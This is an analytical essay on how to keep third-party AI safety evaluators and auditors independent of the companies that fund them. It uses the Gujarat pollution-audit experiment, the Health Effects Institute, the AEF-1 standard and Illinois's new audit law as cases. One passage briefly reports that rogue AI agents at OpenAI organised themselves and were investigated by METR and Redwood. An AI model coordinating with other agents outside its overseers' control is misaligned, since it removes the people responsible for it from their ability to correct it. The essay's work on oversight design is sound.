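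The field may be opening up. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme, have grown about twentyfold in three years. But the field's usual donors help fund places on the programme, so new people may bring less variety than one would expect from their numbers.

### One institute, several rivals or shared equipment

With a single institute, a company, minister or donor has only one organization to pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that pressure has a 20 percent chance of stopping an institute from publishing a damaging finding. With three institutes, the public will still hear about the finding unless all three stay silent.

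| Arrangement | Chance that any one institute stays silent | Chance that the public hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One large institute | 20% | 20% |
| Three institutes with separate donors | 20% | 0.8% |
| Three weaker institutes with separate donors | 40% | 6.4% |
| Three institutes with a main donor in common | 20% | 10.1% |

In the last row, half of the risk comes from the donor, who has a 10 percent chance of silencing all three institutes at once. Three institutes with the same main donor are therefore much less of an improvement over one than they seem. With separate donors, three institutes would do worse than one only if each had more than a 58 percent chance of staying silent.

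The calculation assumes that each of the three evaluators could find the problem alone, which might take a large team. It also leaves out the risk that a company will hire whichever evaluator asks for the least. That risk remains unless every credible evaluator keeps to the same minimum terms.

Many small groups could instead share equipment. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* recommends starting with small collaborations between scientists from different fields and letting them grow until they can ask governments for a joint facility, as astronomers have done with telescopes. It argues that if a government or company set one goal for everybody, the field could be unprepared for unexpected dangers. It also accepts that central direction can work with the right goal, and cites Britain's AI Security Institute as a fairly centralised body that leaves room for open-ended science.

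The computers used to train a large model would have to be close together because their chips must exchange data very quickly. For this reason, Juijn and colleagues reject a plan to put a computing site in every member country. But groups elsewhere could use a shared site remotely and keep their own employers and donors.

Whoever allocated time on the machines would have considerable power over what the groups studied. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team computing power, but the team could not get what it asked for. An expensive facility can also take money from researchers who don't need the facility. In the 1990s, physicists who studied solids and liquids told Congress that a giant particle accelerator planned for the United States would deprive their field of funding, and the government canceled it.

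Shared computers would be most useful to researchers developing safety methods, because these researchers need to run experiments and other groups can repeat their work. The computers would be little help to a team investigating what happened inside OpenAI. That team would need the company's records, staff who can keep secrets, and enough bargaining power to publish its findings. A few well-funded evaluators with different donors are better suited to such investigations than a single institute or dozens of small groups.

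## Rules that separate the payer from the finding

Having several well-funded evaluators does little for the public if each company can choose and pay the most lenient one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution.

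### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court set up a system of yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify any who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

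These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable.

The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random to follow new rules:

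1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

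The other plants hired their own auditors as before. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of these plants, which let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 83% | 68% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
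| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Many of the false readings lay just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore can't come only from recruiting more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely high readings at other plants account for much of this difference, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator had power over the plants and acted on the results. It seldom punished small violations severely, but when a reading was more than ten times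 the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off more than 70 percent of the time. This probably explains why the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, while the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They have some evidence about the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have contributed. They also have tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants after the colleges re-checked one of their clients.

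The rules probably depended on one another. If an auditor cares only about money and the colleges re-check one reading in five, a false reading is profitable unless the loss from getting caught is more than five times the gain. When plants choose their auditors, the gain can include years of business from clients who want a lenient report, so the loss has to be very large. Random assignment removes most of that gain, so a modest penalty is enough. Re-checks are still needed because an auditor could otherwise accept the higher fee and still take a bribe. Even an honest auditor could not afford to take all the readings without the higher fee.

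Together the rules stopped plants from influencing auditors through their fees, because a plant could neither hire a lenient auditor nor refuse to pay a strict one. Auditors already had some leverage to get into plants, because by law a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. None of the rules dealt with auditors who hoped for a job at a plant. The experiment was short, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might have colluded if it had run longer.

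### From pollution to AI

Two teams that measure the same waste water should get roughly the same number, but AI evaluators have no comparable standard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure a test result reveals much outside the settings tested. Two honest teams could therefore disagree about whether a model is safe, and a bonus for matching the second team might teach evaluators to imitate it. Re-checks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it described, whether another team gets the same scores, and whether the company's logs support the report. The teams doing the re-checks would also need access to the company.

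Random assignment requires several evaluators who can do the work, and there might be only a handful. Even a draw among three would stop the company from picking its favourite. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business. That advice fits AI, since METR and Redwood were on their last day at OpenAI before they understood how its rogue agents had organised themselves.

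Random assignment would be a mistake for research on safety methods, because researchers need to choose their own questions. The central pool is more useful to them because it lets a company pay for research without deciding who does it. The idea has been tried for much longer in research on air pollution.

### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of the car industry wanted research on vehicle emissions that both sides could trust. The result was the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit that opened in 1980. Its structure keeps the sponsors several steps away from any one study:

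1. The EPA and the worldwide motor vehicle industry both pay into its core budget.
2. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of its board.
3. The board appoints a Research Committee without asking the sponsors. This committee selects all studies by competition.
4. The board also appoints a separate Review Committee, which examines all the results.
5. The institute publishes every result, positive or negative, with a detailed commentary from the Review Committee.

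The separation between the committees matters because people who chose a study may want to defend it. At HEI Energy, an affiliate that studies the health effects of oil and gas extraction, the research committee writes the calls for proposals, picks the winners and oversees the studies. After years of supporting a project, that committee would be a poor judge of its results.

Under this structure, a car maker can't reward a friendly scientist with a grant or stop a damaging paper from being published. It can still reduce the total budget by leaving, and it has a say in choosing board members. A sceptic could object that the board will exclude anyone the EPA or the industry strongly distrusts, and so may appoint committees that avoid the most divisive questions.

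At Congress's request, GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined the institute's organisation and internal controls, the credibility and relevance of its research, its success in reducing disputes over data, and whether it was worth the money. By then 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers were helping to pay for it. The institute has survived for more than four decades, which suggests that both sides find it useful. But this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have found if industry had funded them directly.

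An AI version of the institute would face two further problems. Safety researchers often need access to the sponsor's model, whereas scientists can measure air pollution without a car maker's permission. Public funding would also do less to balance the companies' funding. The EPA regulates the companies that share the institute's costs, but governments that might co-sponsor AI research often want their own AI industry to succeed.

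A July 2025 proposal in Tech Policy Press calls on frontier AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. Such a fund would stop a company from withholding payment from an evaluator that criticised it. The evaluators' independence would still depend largely on who appointed the people running the fund. If the Forum, which is the industry's own body, kept that power, an evaluator that criticised one company might have to apply to all of them for its next grant.

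### OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute already runs a pooled fund for research on safety methods, the Alignment Project, with more than £27 million from governments, charities and companies. OpenAI announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it would contribute $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund. The projects cover subjects including game theory, cryptography and cognitive science, and each typically receives between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI's contribution could pay for five of the largest projects or more than 100 of the smallest.

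OpenAI says its grant does not influence the selection process but lets the institute fund more proposals that experts have already reviewed. If so, OpenAI could not have steered that round towards methods it favoured, because the proposals had already been submitted. This makes the grant much safer than a programme in which a company chooses the recipients. Holman and Bruner showed that such a programme could mislead a field without changing anyone's mind.

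OpenAI can still decide whether to pay into the next round. If the institute came to rely on the money, its staff might hesitate to support research that made OpenAI's approach to safety look hopeless. The institute also tests OpenAI's models before release, so in a dispute it could now lose both the grant and its access to the models. The institute could reduce this pressure by asking companies to commit money for many years at once, with no right to withdraw it.

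The Alignment Project suits work that outsiders can do without access to a company's secrets. OpenAI says AI companies are better placed to do research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power. The fund offers some projects computing resources, but pooled funding does not require any company to open its records.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum wrote *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* as a standard for its members' work. Under AEF-1, the company that made the AI system can't have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose conflicts relevant to each evaluation, including some kinds of share ownership. A checklist also covers whether anyone on the evaluation works for the company or its direct competitors at the same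 time. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

The standard rules out the crudest forms of financial influence, such as a company owning its evaluator, but it is less effective against pressure through employment. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

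He gives several examples:

- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The checklist still recorded "No" under simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, within about a year of leaving that company. The report's checklist does not mention his old job.
- Luke Hewitt had been a consultant to OpenAI before he co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of its models, GPT-4o.

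None of these examples shows that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR appears to have disclosed more than the checklist required. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could also cover all three cases. But a checklist is meant to catch what a busy or reluctant evaluator leaves out, and adding questions about the past four years and any current job talks would take almost no effort.

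Bak-Coleman found a similar gap concerning competitors. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the assessor but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the shares, Goodfire must disclose them but may continue the assessment. The public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

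An evaluator can also meet every condition in AEF-1 and still worry that a harsh report will end its access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, addresses this more directly. It calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It would also let evaluators speak to a company's board without going through its managers, and would limit redactions to a fixed period and a short list of reasons.

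The letter would also bar embedded evaluators from accepting any reward that depends on their findings and from having other significant business with the company. Anthropic's evaluator Faculty might fail the second condition because its owner, Accenture, has a partnership with Anthropic, although the letter does not specify whether an owner's business counts.

Companies can ignore the letter, because it has no legal force. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators draws on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the nuclear regulator, so a plant's managers can't fire them or send them home for an unwelcome report.

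### Recusal, shares and cooling-off periods

Individual institutes have added rules about their own staff. Transluce removes from an evaluation anyone who works for the AI developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. The rule covers board members and contractors as well as employees. People with other potential conflicts must report them, and Transluce may then remove those people too or have someone check their work more closely. Transluce itself owns no shares in AI developers. If a developer pays for an evaluation, both it and Transluce must say so, even when the developer uses the report only to satisfy a regulator.

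METR relies more on its broad test of how far a well-informed outsider would trust the assessment. The test can catch conflicts that nobody thought to list, but METR judges for itself whether it passes. Transluce's rule is more predictable where it applies, although Transluce decides which interests are "significant".

Recusal works well when a tie is easy to identify, such as a block of shares, but not when nearly everyone has a similar tie. If half of an evaluator's staff have friends at Anthropic, the evaluator can't remove them all and still do the job. Disclosure removes nobody, so it doesn't block any influence on its own, but it helps readers decide how far to trust a report and gives critics something to check.

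The January 2026 proposal for *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further than either policy. It would limit shareholdings and require cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies. Someone who evaluated a company in March could not join it in April, so evaluators would have less reason to write a lenient report in the hope of being hired. But these rules would make fewer people willing to become auditors, and a long cooling-off period would keep recruits from AI companies off the work they understand best.

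Staff of METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and AVERI helped write the proposal. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, has itself accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. The proposal calls for standard contract terms, so that companies can't look for a lenient auditor, and for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The nonprofit would be modeled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since a 2002 law.

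An auditor of auditors would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat, but companies would still choose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that re-checks are a weak deterrent on their own, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. They cite a study that compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* recognises the danger and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

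### Legal protection for outsiders and employees

Researchers who test an AI product without the maker's permission may break its terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise, from a company or in law, that good-faith researchers will not face lawsuits or lose their accounts for such work. Software security already has comparable protections, along with rewards for reporting faults. Many speakers at a 2024 workshop organised by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence wanted the same for AI, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). One of them, Nicholas Carlini, had made models reveal personal information from their training data and had extracted parts of a commercial model, which is work that can expose serious flaws but looks a lot like an attack.

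*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours that apply only to researchers who follow established good practice, so that real attackers can't use them as a defence. A safe harbour prevents a company from punishing research on its released products, but it doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models or internal records. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides a little of this access. Under the code, companies whose models could pose systemic risks need to let outside evaluators test them for free (Fortune, 2026). This saves small institutes money, but a company may still have considerable say over which evaluators get access.

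Employees need a different kind of protection because their employer can dismiss them. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, the largest developers must provide anonymous internal channels and not retaliate against people who use them, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

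The Act makes it illegal to dismiss someone for reporting a danger, but proving the reason for a dismissal can be difficult. Applying a ban on retaliation to the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals would require evidence from inside the company. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and lawmakers amended it to make clear that private citizens cannot sue under it. A dismissed researcher would apparently have to persuade the attorney general to take the case or rely on some other law. The Act's protections for people who report dangers also do not give a researcher the right to publish an ordinary paper that the company would rather keep private.

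### Who will audit the companies in Illinois

The same Act is the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of AI companies' safety practices. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must "retain independent third parties" to check whether they are following their own published safety frameworks, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*.

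The company therefore chooses its auditor and presumably pays the bill, as the plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the developer as the party that retains the auditor. The Act sets rules on the auditor's access and on how the results are reported and published, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. These rules help with two channels, because a company that refuses all auditors will break the law, and a company that is audited has to publish a redacted summary of the results. The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to National Law Review.

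Money can still influence the audit, because a company that dislikes its auditor can apparently hire another one the following year. The audit is also narrow, since it checks whether the company complied with its own framework. The Act lists topics that every framework must cover, including how the company defines catastrophic risk and what it does to prevent it, but the company writes the details. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had complied with a weak framework.

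It is also unclear who is qualified to do the audits. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, expected small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms to do them. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the Act describes does not yet exist. Large accounting firms could supply auditors quickly, but some of them may also sell AI companies' products or hope to.

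OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the House by 110 votes to none. Concerns raised by Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets. The companies' advice was valuable because they know more than legislators about what an auditor would need to see, but they also had an interest in an audit they could accept. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

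The Act's penalties are small for the companies it covers. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and a negligible share for the largest. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. Illinois's officials will receive fuller reports than the public, but they will have far less power to act on them than Gujarat's regulator had.

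Illinois could still bring its audits closer to the Gujarat model before 2028. The state could draw each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, collect a fixed fee from the company, and pay another firm to repeat part of the work. The company could then no longer replace an auditor whose report it disliked. With only a few firms on the list, the state might have to let each auditor stay with the same company for several years.
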